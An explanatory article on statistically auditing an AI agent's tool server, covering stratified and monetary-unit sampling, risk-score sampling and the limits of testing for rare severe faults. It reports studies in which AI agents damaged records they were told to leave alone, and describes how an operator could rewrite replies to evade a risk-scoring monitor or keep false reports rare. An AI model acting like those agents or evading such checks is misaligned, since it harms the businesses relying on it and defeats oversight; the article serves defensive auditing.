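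Recent methods let the auditor choose what to check next as well as when to stop. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues audited an AI system that extracts facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent in its worst category. Their automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, and some of their audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method in which AI models judge every item and earlier results determine how likely a human is to check each one.

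For a tool server, the first method can quickly show that one kind of call is going wrong. It can't estimate the divergence rate because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, freely chosen cases don't show average performance. The second method can estimate an average because each item's chance of selection is known.

The shop should still go back to $1 when the version changes. If it has built up $15 on version 4.2, a few dozen matches on version 4.3 would take it past $20, even though they are almost no evidence about the new code.

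As an alarm, the shop can also bet in the opposite direction, that the rate has risen from 0.1 to 1 percent. Each divergence then multiplies its money by 10 and each match by about 0.991. Two divergences among the first 175 or so checks bring the money past $20. After 600 matches, however, the shop has less than half a cent left and needs at least four divergences to raise the alarm. Zhou and colleagues address this by spreading the starting money over many possible starting points, so that a new fault does not first have to outweigh a long clean record.

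## Checking high-stakes calls more often

A simple random sample consists mostly of low-stakes calls. A sample of 300 calls from the invented month would contain, on average, about 285 routine calls, 14 larger ones and fewer than one high-value call. About 47 percent of such samples would contain no high-value calls. A clean sample limits the number of divergences to about 395, but if those included all 100 high-value calls and 295 larger ones, they would involve almost $600,000. The earlier figure of about $20,000 was calculated as if each divergence cost the average of $50.

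The shop can get a much tighter limit on the money at risk by checking expensive calls more often and correcting for this when it calculates the result.

### Calls too important to sample

Under paragraph .21 of the PCAOB standard, an auditor should individually examine items for which accepting some sampling risk is not justified, such as an item that could alone be wrong by as much as the auditor can tolerate for the whole account. The shop can bear a loss of $2,000 a month on this server, and one false report about a $4,800 payment would put it over that limit. Any divergence among the 100 high-value calls would also be critical under the severity classes defined earlier.

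The shop therefore checks all 100, which takes about 17 hours. These checks can't undo an irreversible payment, but they remove the sampling uncertainty for 24 percent of the month's money. The shop can then draw its 300 sampled checks from the other 39,900 calls.

### Dividing 300 checks between two groups

Stratified sampling means splitting the population into groups, called strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. The PCAOB notes that grouping similar items, often by recorded value, can reduce the number an auditor needs to examine. The shop already has two suitable groups, the 38,000 routine calls and the 1,900 larger ones.

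The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of checks *n* between groups. Group *h* should receive

*n*ₕ = *n* · *N*ₕ*σ*ₕ / Σ *N*ₖ*σ*ₖ

where *N*ₕ is the number of calls in the group and *σ*ₕ is the standard deviation, within the group, of whatever the user wants to estimate. The sum runs over all groups. According to GUS's *Neyman allocation*, a glossary entry from Poland's statistics office, this gives the smallest sampling error for a given sample size.

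The best split depends on whether the shop wants to estimate the number of divergences or the money involved. If a share *p* of a group's calls diverge, the standard deviation per call is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for the count, and that figure multiplied by the value of a call for the money. If both groups have the same divergence rate, the shop should estimate the count by checking 286 routine calls and 14 larger ones, in proportion to their numbers. To estimate the money, it should check 150 of each, because each group moves $760,000.

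At a divergence rate of 0.5 percent, the diverging calls in these two groups would be worth about $7,600. The standard error of the estimated value is about $14,600 with the 286/14 split and $6,100 with the 150/150 split. But the equal split is worse for estimating the number of divergences. If all 300 checks are clean, its upper bound is about 750, almost twice the bound from a simple random sample.

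If larger calls diverged in 2 percent of cases and routine calls in 0.5 percent, the best split for money would be about 200 larger calls and 100 routine ones. Under the rule in GUS, the number of checks should also be inversely proportional to the square root of the time or money each check takes, so if larger calls took four times as long to check, the ratio of larger to routine calls checked would halve.

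The shop has to guess the divergence rates or take them from earlier months. It should not put an observed rate of zero into the formula, because that makes *σ*ₕ zero and assigns the group no checks. Assuming equal rates is safer unless there is good evidence that they differ.

### Putting the groups back together

Suppose the shop uses the 150/150 split and finds four divergences in its 400 checks, one in a high-value call, two in larger calls and one in a routine call. The raw rate is 1 percent, but this overstates how often calls diverge because the shop checked high-value and larger calls far more often than routine ones. To correct for this, the shop should weight each result by one divided by the call's chance of selection.

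| Group | Calls | Checks | Chance of selection | Weight | Divergences found | Estimated divergences | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-value | 100 | 100 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | $4,800 |
| Larger | 1,900 | 150 | 7.9% | 12.7 | 2 | 25 | $10,133 |
| Routine | 38,000 | 150 | 0.39% | 253.3 | 1 | 253 | $5,067 |
| All | 40,000 | 400 | | | 4 | 280 | $20,000 |

The estimated divergence rate is 0.7 percent of calls, and the estimated value is 1 percent of the money. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. As set out in *Stratified Sampling*, a chapter of online statistics notes, it estimates a total as

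*T* = Σ *y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ, summed over the sampled calls

where *π*ᵢ is the chance of selecting call *i*. To count divergences, the user sets *y*ᵢ to 1 for a divergence and 0 for a match. To estimate money, *y*ᵢ is the misreported amount.

The weights remove the bias because a divergent call enters the sample with probability *π*ᵢ and then counts as 1/*π*ᵢ, so on average it contributes 1. This works for any probabilities, provided the shop knows each one and none is zero. If 100 of the month's 200 divergences are in calls that the sampling program always skips, the estimate will average 100 however many other calls the shop checks. If someone picks extra calls by hand, nobody knows what weight to give them.

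A very small chance of selection is allowed but makes the estimate erratic. A divergent call with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection adds nothing to the estimate in almost every sample, but adds 10,000 divergences when it is selected.

### Selecting dollars instead of calls

"Larger" calls are typically worth $400, but some may be worth $150 and others $900, and the 150/150 split treats them alike. Auditors often avoid this problem with monetary-unit sampling. Under the GAO manual, every dollar in the population has an equal chance of selection, and the auditor examines the item that contains the selected dollar.

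After the shop sets the high-value calls aside, $1,520,000 remains. For 300 draws, the sampling interval is $1,520,000 / 300, or about $5,067. The shop puts the calls in random order so that patterns in the traffic don't line up with the interval. It then keeps a running total of the calls' values and picks a random starting point within the first $5,067. If that is dollar 2,310, it checks the call containing that dollar, then those containing dollars 7,377, 12,444 and so on.

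A call's chance of selection is its value divided by the interval, which is about 8 percent for a $400 call and 0.4 percent for a $20 call. The sample will contain about 150 calls from each group, as in the best split for money, but a $900 call now has an 18 percent chance of selection. A call worth at least the interval is always selected. If the shop had left the high-value calls in the pool and made 300 draws from the full $2,000,000, each $4,800 call would have had only a 72 percent chance.

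If none of the 300 draws finds a divergence, the rule of three puts the upper bound on misreported dollars at 3 × $5,067, or about $15,200, with 95 percent confidence. The shop then adds any misreported value it found among the high-value calls, so one misreported $4,800 payment would bring the total to about $20,000.

The bound applies whether the misreported money is in a few larger calls or many routine ones. It is still far above the $2,000 that the shop can afford to lose, and reducing it to that level would take about 2,280 clean draws. It also limits the number of divergences less tightly, since $15,200 could be 760 routine refunds.

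### Basic precision and partial errors

Section 545 A of the GAO manual calls the $15,200 basic precision, the minimum allowance for sampling risk when the sample contains no errors. Errors in items smaller than the sampling interval add a further allowance, called incremental precision.

Many errors affect only part of a call's value. Suppose the server reports a $400 refund but the customer receives $100. The misreported amount is $300, or 75 percent of the reported value. The GAO manual multiplies that percentage by the sampling interval, which gives a projected error of 0.75 × $5,067 = $3,800, because the selected call represents $5,067 of the population, including many calls that nobody checked. For a call at least as large as the interval, the auditor counts only the actual error, because every such call is in the sample and represents only itself.

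The manual leaves the calculation of incremental precision to software. With the Stringer bound, a common formula for it, the result for this refund is:

| Component | Amount |
|---|---|
| Projected error | $3,800 |
| Basic precision | $15,200 |
| Incremental precision | $2,800 |
| Upper bound on misreported value | $21,800 |

A shop may also sample, say, refunds and supplier payments separately. The method in the GAO manual for combining the samples is to add the incremental precision from every sample to the largest basic precision. If each sample consists of 150 draws from $760,000, each has a basic precision of $15,200, and so does the combination. Adding the two basic precisions would give $30,400, which is too pessimistic, as is the sum of the separate bounds for four tools.

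### A $20 call that loses $2,000

The bound assumes that no call can lose more than its recorded value. The GAO manual makes this a condition for using the method. For example, an item with a selected amount of $1,000 must not be misstated by more than $1,000. This is usually true when an auditor looks for overstated assets. If a company records that a customer owes it $1,000, the worst case is that the customer owes nothing, which is an error of $1,000. The manual warns that the assumption may fail for understatements.

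A tool server can easily break the assumption that a call loses no more than its recorded amount. Suppose an agent requests a $20 refund, and the server confuses cents with dollars and sends $2,000, but reports "Refund of $20.00 issued". The call loses $1,980 but has only a 0.4 percent chance of being selected. If this happened 20 times in the month, the shop would lose $39,600, and a sample of 300 draws would miss all 20 calls about 92 percent of the time. In that case, the shop would report with 95 percent confidence that it lost at most $15,200.

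The remedy is to base each call's chance of selection on the most it could lose. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes this as sampling with probability proportional to an error bound, and notes that financial auditors use the reported dollar value as that bound. Suppose the payment company's settings limit the loss on any routine call to $100 and on any larger call to its recorded value. The error bounds then total $4,560,000, the interval is $15,200, and a clean sample gives an upper bound of $45,600. This is three times the earlier upper bound, but it also covers overpayments up to the limit. Losses without a known ceiling need a different approach.

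Monetary-unit sampling would also miss calls with no recorded value, such as address changes, which move no money. The shop can give such calls an assumed maximum loss or put them in a separate group and sample it at random.

### Using a risk score to set the chances

The shop can use more than recorded value to decide which calls to check. An AI model could read every log entry and estimate the probability that the server's report is false, perhaps from unusual wording or a slow reply. The shop should use this estimate to set each call's chance of selection, then pick the calls with a random number generator. It should save each chance with the log entry, since the weights depend on it.

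Suppose the model flags 2,000 of the 39,900 calls, and these contain 150 of the 200 divergences. Using all 300 checks on flagged calls would leave the other 50 divergences with no chance of selection. Neyman's formula assigns about 83 checks to flagged calls and 217 to the rest, because the unflagged group is much larger. This allocation lowers the standard error of the estimated number of divergences from about 162 with uniform sampling to 109.

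The score can also contribute to the estimate itself. If *f*ᵢ is the model's estimated probability that call *i* diverges, the estimated number of divergences is

Σ *f*ᵢ (over all calls) + Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ) / *π*ᵢ (over the sampled calls)

The first sum is the estimate from the model alone. The second corrects it by comparing the model's predictions with the state checks, using the same weights as before. The more accurate the model, the smaller the correction and the more precise the estimate, but even a bad model does not bias it.

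*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) applies similar ideas to estimating the misstated share of a company's transactions. Its method uses predictions to choose which transactions to sample if they are accurate enough, and stops using predictions that turn out to be unrelated to the errors. The results are given as confidence sequences.

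### Selective auditing

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence score between 0 and 1 to catch errors as decisions arrive. An expert reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-checks each one above it with a small probability *γ*. The aim is to let no more than a chosen share *α* of all errors escape review.

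The threshold moves with the results. An error above it suggests that the score is missing problems, so the threshold rises by *η*(1 − *γ* − *α*)/*γ*, where *η* is a step size. An error below it lowers the threshold by *ηα*. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape will be within

(1/*η* + 1/*γ*) / (expected number of errors)

of the target *α*, however poor the scores are. The spot checks are essential to this guarantee, since without them nobody would learn about errors with high confidence scores.

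The guarantee is weak when errors are rare, as the paper acknowledges. If the shop's target is to let at most 10 percent of errors escape and it sets both *γ* and *η* to 0.05, the margin for 200 divergences is 40/200, or 20 percentage points, so as many as 30 percent could escape. A single error above the threshold would also raise the threshold by 0.85, and bringing it back down would take 170 errors below it. A variant in the paper instead limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. With a target of 0.1 percent and the same settings, it guarantees that unreviewed errors make up at most 0.2 percent of decisions, or 80 of the month's 40,000 calls.

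In one experiment, GPT-5.4 judged eight times whether each AI response to a harmful request was safe, and the share of "safe" votes became the confidence score. On the 7,040 responses in SORRY-Bench, the share of errors that escaped was close to the target for all three methods tested. On the 1,361 responses in StrongREJECT, it was slightly above the target for two of them. The methods generally needed fewer reviews than random auditing, both in these tests and in others on labelling text and images.

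However, 30 percent of the SORRY-Bench responses and 21 percent of the StrongREJECT responses were errors, far more than the shop would expect from its server. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the expert is always right and corrects every error on review. As with Dodge's plan, the shop's feedback on refunds would arrive late.

### Adaptive human auditing

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* combines AI judges with human checks, and is closer to a spot check because it estimates an average. The method samples uniformly until it has about 30 human answers. It then estimates how unpredictable each item's human answer is and makes the item's chance of a check proportional to that answer's estimated standard deviation, which is Neyman allocation applied to individual items. A minimum chance keeps every item eligible.

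The researchers used the method to estimate how often an AI model agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. The method needed about 870 human answers for a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method. In simulations, sampling with the learned chances needed about 10 percent fewer human answers than uniform sampling. Focusing on items where the judges were uncertain did about as well as uniform sampling, but focusing on items where they disagreed did markedly worse. Disagreement between two models may therefore not be a good reason to check a call.

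The savings may not carry over to tool servers. The averages in these experiments were between 50 and 62 percent, so every few checks gave the method information about where to check next. At a divergence rate of 0.5 percent, 300 checks would find one or two divergences, which is too few to guide later checks.

### When the score misses a whole class

A risk score based on log entries is likely to miss divergences whose replies look normal. Suppose the server has 100 divergences, all address updates that also erased a customer's opt-out from advertising, and the score flags none of them. If the shop checks only flagged calls, it will find none of the 100. If it checks 280 of the 2,000 flagged calls and 20 of the rest, the estimate is unbiased but nearly useless, because about 95 percent of samples would contain none of the 100 and a sample with one would give an estimate of 1,895 divergences.

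Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use survey data on a presidential candidate's approval rating to demonstrate the problem. They trained a model on a small dataset, so its uncertainty scores were poor, and sampling by those scores gave noisier estimates than uniform sampling. They fix this by setting each response's chance of being sampled between the chances the two methods would give it, using an estimate of the model's errors and allowing for error in that estimate. The mixture beat both methods in this test. In theory it is never worse than uniform sampling, but the proof applies to large samples and requires a good estimate of the best mixture.

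The shop can use a simpler mixture by drawing 150 calls uniformly from all 39,900 and another 150 from the flagged ones. The next table compares the designs when the score misses all 100 divergences.

| Design | Average checks on unflagged calls | Standard error of the estimate | Upper bound on unflagged divergences if those checks are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 uniform | 285 | 115 | 400 |
| 280 flagged, 20 unflagged | 20 | 435 | 5,300 |
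| 150 uniform, 150 flagged | 142 | 163 | 790 |

Half the checks are uniform, so every call has at least half the chance of being checked that it would have in a fully uniform sample. The standard error is therefore at most about 1.4 times what uniform sampling would give, however bad the score is. If the score works as well as in the earlier example, the mixture reduces the standard error from 162 to about 123.

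The uniform half also limits what a server's operator can gain by learning how the score works. The operator could rewrite the server's replies so that the model rates them as low-risk, but this would avoid only the extra checks, not the 150 chosen without using the score.

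## Why rare but severe divergences escape the sample

The user can use a risk score or a recorded amount to target dangerous calls only if those calls stand out before they are checked. When a severe divergence looks like any other call, the user has to rely on the part of the sample that gives every call an equal chance of selection, and that part rarely includes a bad call when there are only a handful.

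### The chance of catching a few bad calls

Suppose *k* of the *N* calls in a month are severe divergences and the user checks *n* calls at random. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*

| Severe divergences among 40,000 calls | Chance that a sample of 300 contains any | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
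| 1 | 0.75% | 38,000 |
| 5 | 4% | 18,000 |
| 10 | 7% | 10,350 |
| 50 | 31% | 2,325 |
| 400 | 95% | 300 |

To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of ten severe divergences, the shop would have to check about a quarter of the month's calls, which would take more than 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. If a sample of 300 calls contains no divergences, the month could still have about 400, and the shop would have no examples to judge their severity by.

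The chance of catching at least one of a fixed number of bad calls depends on the share of calls the user checks, whereas the upper bound on the rate depends mostly on the number of checks. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that a 10 percent sample has a 65 percent chance of including at least one of ten bad items, whether the list has 1,000 items or 10,000. If the shop's traffic grew to 400,000 calls a month, the chance of 300 checks catching at least one of ten severe divergences would fall from 7 percent to 0.7 percent.

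### Small samples in two other fields

The same arithmetic appears in two 2026 studies, one about research work and one about agents. Neither concerns tool servers.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors question researchers at AI companies about work that AI largely carried out. The researchers would have to explain it without AI help, and a failure would pause any release that depends on it. The paper calculates how many audits give a stated chance of finding at least one failure:

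| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These figures assume that auditors pick the work at random and that failures are independent. The figures are small because the audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding. For ten severe divergences among 40,000 calls, the corresponding figures would be about 2,700, 8,200 and 14,800. Bodkin and colleagues accept that at low failure rates, auditors also need to use signs of risk to decide where to look.

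Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, had nine AI models repeat 20 tasks in simulated business software. The test software reset the database before each run and compared its full contents before and after, so it measured damage done by the agent rather than false reports by a server. In one task, the agent had to reopen an incident but leave alone a change that a review board had not approved. DeepSeek-V3.2 did damage in 4 of 32 runs of that task (12.5 percent).

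The same model did no damage on 14 other tasks, each run eight times. With eight clean runs, the two-sided 95 percent interval for a task's damage rate still reaches 36.9 percent. The one-sided formula for a clean sample gives an upper limit of 31 percent. If a task's true damage rate were 12.5 percent, all eight runs would be clean about a third of the time.

No model did damage in every run of any task, so a single test run could not reliably identify the dangerous models. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task. Khurdi calculates that, at that rate, an auditor needs about 18 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing damage at least once. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly common, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, where damage may be rarer and harder to find.

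### Too few, not yet triggered, or selective

The simplest reason a severe divergence escapes the sample is that it is rare. The bad calls are on the list and each could be drawn, but there are few of them. More checks help in this case. Increasing the number of checks from 300 to 3,000 raises the chance of catching at least one of ten bad calls from 7 to 54 percent.

Checking more calls does not help if the condition that triggers the fault never arose in the sampled period. If the shop samples calls from 1 to 20 October and the server fails only during the month-end invoice run, even checking every call in those 20 days would miss the fault. Littlewood and Strigini write in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that software typically fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than because some measurable stress became too high. A server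 that handles 1,000 calls an hour without trouble may therefore fail on one unusual call.

Large results are a common trigger for these divergences. In Khurdi's study, the component that ran database queries silently returned at most 100 rows unless the query set its own limit. Khurdi found this in a preliminary audit and set explicit limits. A tool server built on such a component would export a list of 80 customers correctly and lose most of a list of 10,000, but report success both times. If the shop's largest export in October had 90 rows, that month's exports would show no sign of the fault.

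Simultaneous writes can also cause rare but severe divergences. Suppose one agent changes a customer's address while another changes the same customer's phone number. For each call, the server reads the whole record, changes one field and writes the whole record back. If the call updating the phone number reads the record before the new address is saved and writes it back afterwards, it restores the old address, but the server reports only "phone number updated". When traffic doubles, the number of pairs of calls that could collide roughly quadruples, so spot checks from a quiet October are weak evidence of how often this will happen during a December sale.

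The user can record the conditions the sample covered, such as the largest file, the busiest minute and the days of the month, and limit the conclusion to those conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the same program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

An operator or intruder can also make a server misreport selectively. The server can't avoid the sample if the shop chooses unpredictably which replies to check, and does so only after receiving them, but the operator can still keep the false reports few and make each one valuable. If the shop checks 300 replies a month, its chance of finding at least one false report within a year is about 60 percent when there are ten a month and 9 percent when there is one.

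Penalties can make up for some of this. Karamuk and colleagues consider a party that gains *G* if one bad item escapes and loses *R* if an audit catches it. If it cares only about the average outcome, honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when the chance of detection is at least

*G* / (*G* + *R*)

At 0.75 percent, the penalty has to be about 132 times the gain. For one diverted payment of $4,800, that is about $635,000, which few vendors would accept in a contract. Penalties also do nothing about faults the vendor doesn't know about.

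### Why a low rate can still mean a large loss

An upper bound on the divergence rate limits the expected loss only if the loss from a single call is also limited. Suppose a formula turns 300 clean checks into an upper bound of $20,000 on the month's loss, without assuming anything about the cost of a single call. The bound is meant to be wrong at most 5 percent of the time. If exactly one call that month loses $1 million, 99.25 percent of samples miss it and look clean, so the formula gives a false bound 99.25 percent of the time. Raising the bound to $2 million does not fix this, because the one bad call might lose $3 million.

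Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a general version of this. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out the conditions. The true distribution *F* may be any member of a family in which every distribution has a finite mean, every possible mean occurs, and every mixture of two members is also a member. The mixtures cause the trouble. Take any *F* and replace a tiny share *π* of it with a distribution *G* of enormous losses:

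*H* = (1 − *π*)*F* + *πG*

A sample of *n* contains nothing from *G* with probability (1 − *π*)^*n*, which is close to 1 when *π* is small enough. Yet *G* can be extreme enough to move the mean of *H* to any value. Romano and Wolf (2000) state in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* that if a method is certain to give a finite interval under even one of the distributions, its guaranteed confidence level over the whole family is zero. The theorem also covers procedures that decide after each observation whether to continue, so the betting methods used for continuous checking do not avoid this limit.

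The shop can get a valid bound again if it knows the most that a single call can lose. Romano and Wolf assume that every value lies between 0 and 1, and the shop can meet that assumption by dividing each loss by the largest possible loss. If no call can lose more than *C*, 300 clean checks limit the month's loss to about 395 × *C* at 95 percent confidence. That is $39,500 if *C* is $100 and almost $2 million if *C* is $5,000.

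The method of calculation matters even when the loss has a ceiling. Romano and Wolf show that the usual normal approximation and the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data, have a guaranteed confidence level of zero. This is because both methods estimate the loss as exactly zero when the sample contains no divergences.

### How far testing can go

Suppose the shop could tolerate one critical divergence a year, or one in 480,000 calls. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher, it would need about 1.44 million checks that find no critical divergence. It would have to check every call for three years, and the vendor would have to leave the server unchanged throughout.

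Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants have known this problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini derive a simple formula for an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate. If the system has run for a time *t*₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, an observer would have to have already watched a billion, which would take more than 100,000 years. The same reasoning applies to calls. If 300 checks find no divergence, there is an even chance that the next 300 calls will have none, but only a 0.75 percent chance that all of the month's other 39,700 calls will have none.

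A favourable prior gives a better figure, but Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who needs a million hours and tests for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million hours before testing begins. A vendor's record supports only a modest prior belief. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the same kind of calculation gives an expected probability of success next time of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successful versions, the eleventh has a 92 percent expected probability of success, assuming it resembles the others.

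Butler and Finelli (1993) reach the same conclusion from test times in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. With one copy under test, the expected wait for a single failure is more than 1.1 million years, and with 10,000 copies it is 114 years. Their calculation assumes a constant chance of failure for each input. If the chance varied over time, as it would for a server that fails only at month-end, they would need even more testing.

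Running tests faster than real time helps when a system receives few inputs. In Butler and Finelli's example, where each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 1.1 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second and 16 days for one that receives one input a month. They consider this optimistic because someone also has to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than the test. A shop could run a year of invented refunds through a test copy overnight, but it would need an equally fast and reliable state check.

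Cheaper computers have made long tests more practical since then. Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the doubt has shifted to whether the testing software and the program that judges the answers can be trusted. For example, the software that Khurdi's study built on originally repeated a failed run up to five times and kept only the last attempt, which would have hidden many failures. Khurdi disabled this, then searched the code for other places where an error could disappear.

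Littlewood and Strigini also object to readers who say they set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and the budget. For the shop's server, 300 checks a month are enough to detect a common fault, but evidence about rare, severe faults has to come from other measures.

### Checking every irreversible call

The shop already checks all 100 high-value calls, so a single false report among them can escape only if the check misses it. If the check catches 90 percent of divergences, the shop has a 90 percent chance of finding that report, compared with less than 1 percent if it checked a simple random sample of 300 calls.

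The main risk is a list that omits dangerous calls. Khurdi's study includes a register that classifies tools by whether their effects can be undone. Deleting a record and sending a message count as irreversible, but updating a change request counts as reversible because another update can reset the field. Resetting the field, however, does not supply the approval that the change needed. A list based on tool names would miss such an update, just as a list based on amounts misses an address change that sends a parcel to the wrong customer.

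Many small changes can also add up to a severe divergence. In one run, an agent wrongly reassigned 189 cases. Khurdi's method grades a run by its worst single change, and each reassignment was minor, so it graded the run as low severity. The shop should therefore also check any session that changes an unusual number of records.

For large payments, the agent can also wait until software has found the payment in the payment company's records or confirmed that it isn't there. This check keeps the agent from paying again after a false error or telling a supplier that missing money is on its way, but it can't undo a wrong payment. Khurdi likewise argues that safeguards should apply at the moment of commitment on every run, because tests before deployment cannot certify that an agent is safe.

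### Reconciling totals

Comparing totals covers every call and takes little effort. If the refunds and payments in the log add up to $2,000,000 and those on the payment company's statement add up to $1,995,200, the $4,800 gap may be one missing payment. With separate totals for each day and supplier, a reviewer can see where to look.

A payment to the wrong supplier does not change the overall total, but it does show up in totals by supplier, provided they come from the payment company's record of who received the money. Errors can also be hidden by timing. If $30,000 of October's refunds are still pending when the month ends, a missing $4,800 is easy to mistake for one of them unless someone lists the pending refunds and follows each until it completes.

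Checking totals also works for some changes that don't involve money. Suppose the number of customers who have opted out of advertising falls by 130 in a month when only 30 asked to opt back in. Something has erased about 100 opt-outs, even if every reply in the log looks normal. But you can't tell from a count whether the server changed the right number of addresses on the wrong accounts.

A total also tests only the fields it adds up. On Khurdi's approval task, the three models reserved for the main test did damage in 20 runs, and the simulated software's own checks passed 18 of them. Those checks covered whether the incident was open again and whether the change had kept its status, but in the 18 runs the agents had altered other things, such as descriptions and closing notes.

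### Deliberate fault tests

A tester can create a trigger instead of waiting for it to occur. On a test copy of the server, the shop can cut the connection just after the payment company has acted, export lists of 99, 100 and 101 rows, send two updates for one customer at the same moment, or set the clock to the last day of the month. If a trigger always causes the fault, one test is enough to reveal it, however rarely the trigger occurs in ordinary traffic.

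Testers need to repeat a test to catch faults that depend on timing. If one in 20 pairs of simultaneous updates goes wrong, the tester needs to try 59 pairs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The tester also needs to check the state independently.

This method finds only faults that somebody thought to test for. In the software Khurdi used, a notification failed if the recipient was also the sender, and the agent received an empty reply instead of the error. A tester could easily try large messages and lost connections without trying a notification with the same sender and recipient. A test copy may also differ from the live system, especially if it uses the payment company's practice account.

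### Limits on what one call can do

Bounding the loss requires a ceiling, and a cap provides one. The payment company might reject any refund above $100 and any supplier payment above $5,000, and the database might block the server's account from deleting customers. *Design for Validation*, a paper that discusses aircraft computers, recommends designing a system so that its reliability does not directly depend on quantities nobody can measure accurately. A cap follows the same principle because it limits the loss from each mistake without requiring the shop to estimate how often the server confuses cents with dollars.

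The affected system has to enforce the cap, because a faulty tool server may ignore it and report that it complied. The shop also needs a limit on the total, since 395 wrong refunds of $100 each would still cost $39,500. A daily limit on refunds, or on the number of records one session may change, protects against a fault that repeats a small error many times.

Caps do little to limit the harm when the server reports an action that never happened. If it falsely reports paying a $200 insurance premium, the shop could be left without cover for a fire. Caps also don't limit the harm from disclosing a customer's private data, so the shop has to deny the server access to such data or check every call that could reveal it.

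### Following a minor divergence to its cause

Severe divergences may share a cause with minor ones that are easier to catch. Suppose a fault in the server's connection to the payment company produces 200 divergences a month, ten of them severe. A sample of 300 has a 7 percent chance of including a severe one but a 78 percent chance of including at least one of the 200. Even if the only one in the sample is a missing $20 refund, the shop can use it to find the others.

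The checker might notice that the server answered that call after exactly 30 seconds, which suggests it timed out and reported success anyway. Searching the log for 30-second replies could return 240 calls, including some large payments, and the shop can check them all in 40 hours. The estimated divergence rate excludes these extra calls.

*A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) describes a Chicago hospital that lost its entire pharmacy database one night and had to rebuild medication records from paper printouts. Richard Cook and Michael O'Connor reported on the incident and concluded that accidents signal vulnerabilities deep within a system. A missing $20 refund deserves as much attention as a missing $4,800 payment if the code that lost the refund also handles payments of that size.

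Each repair leaves faults that are harder to find. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A severe fault of this kind may cause no minor divergences that would help anyone find it.
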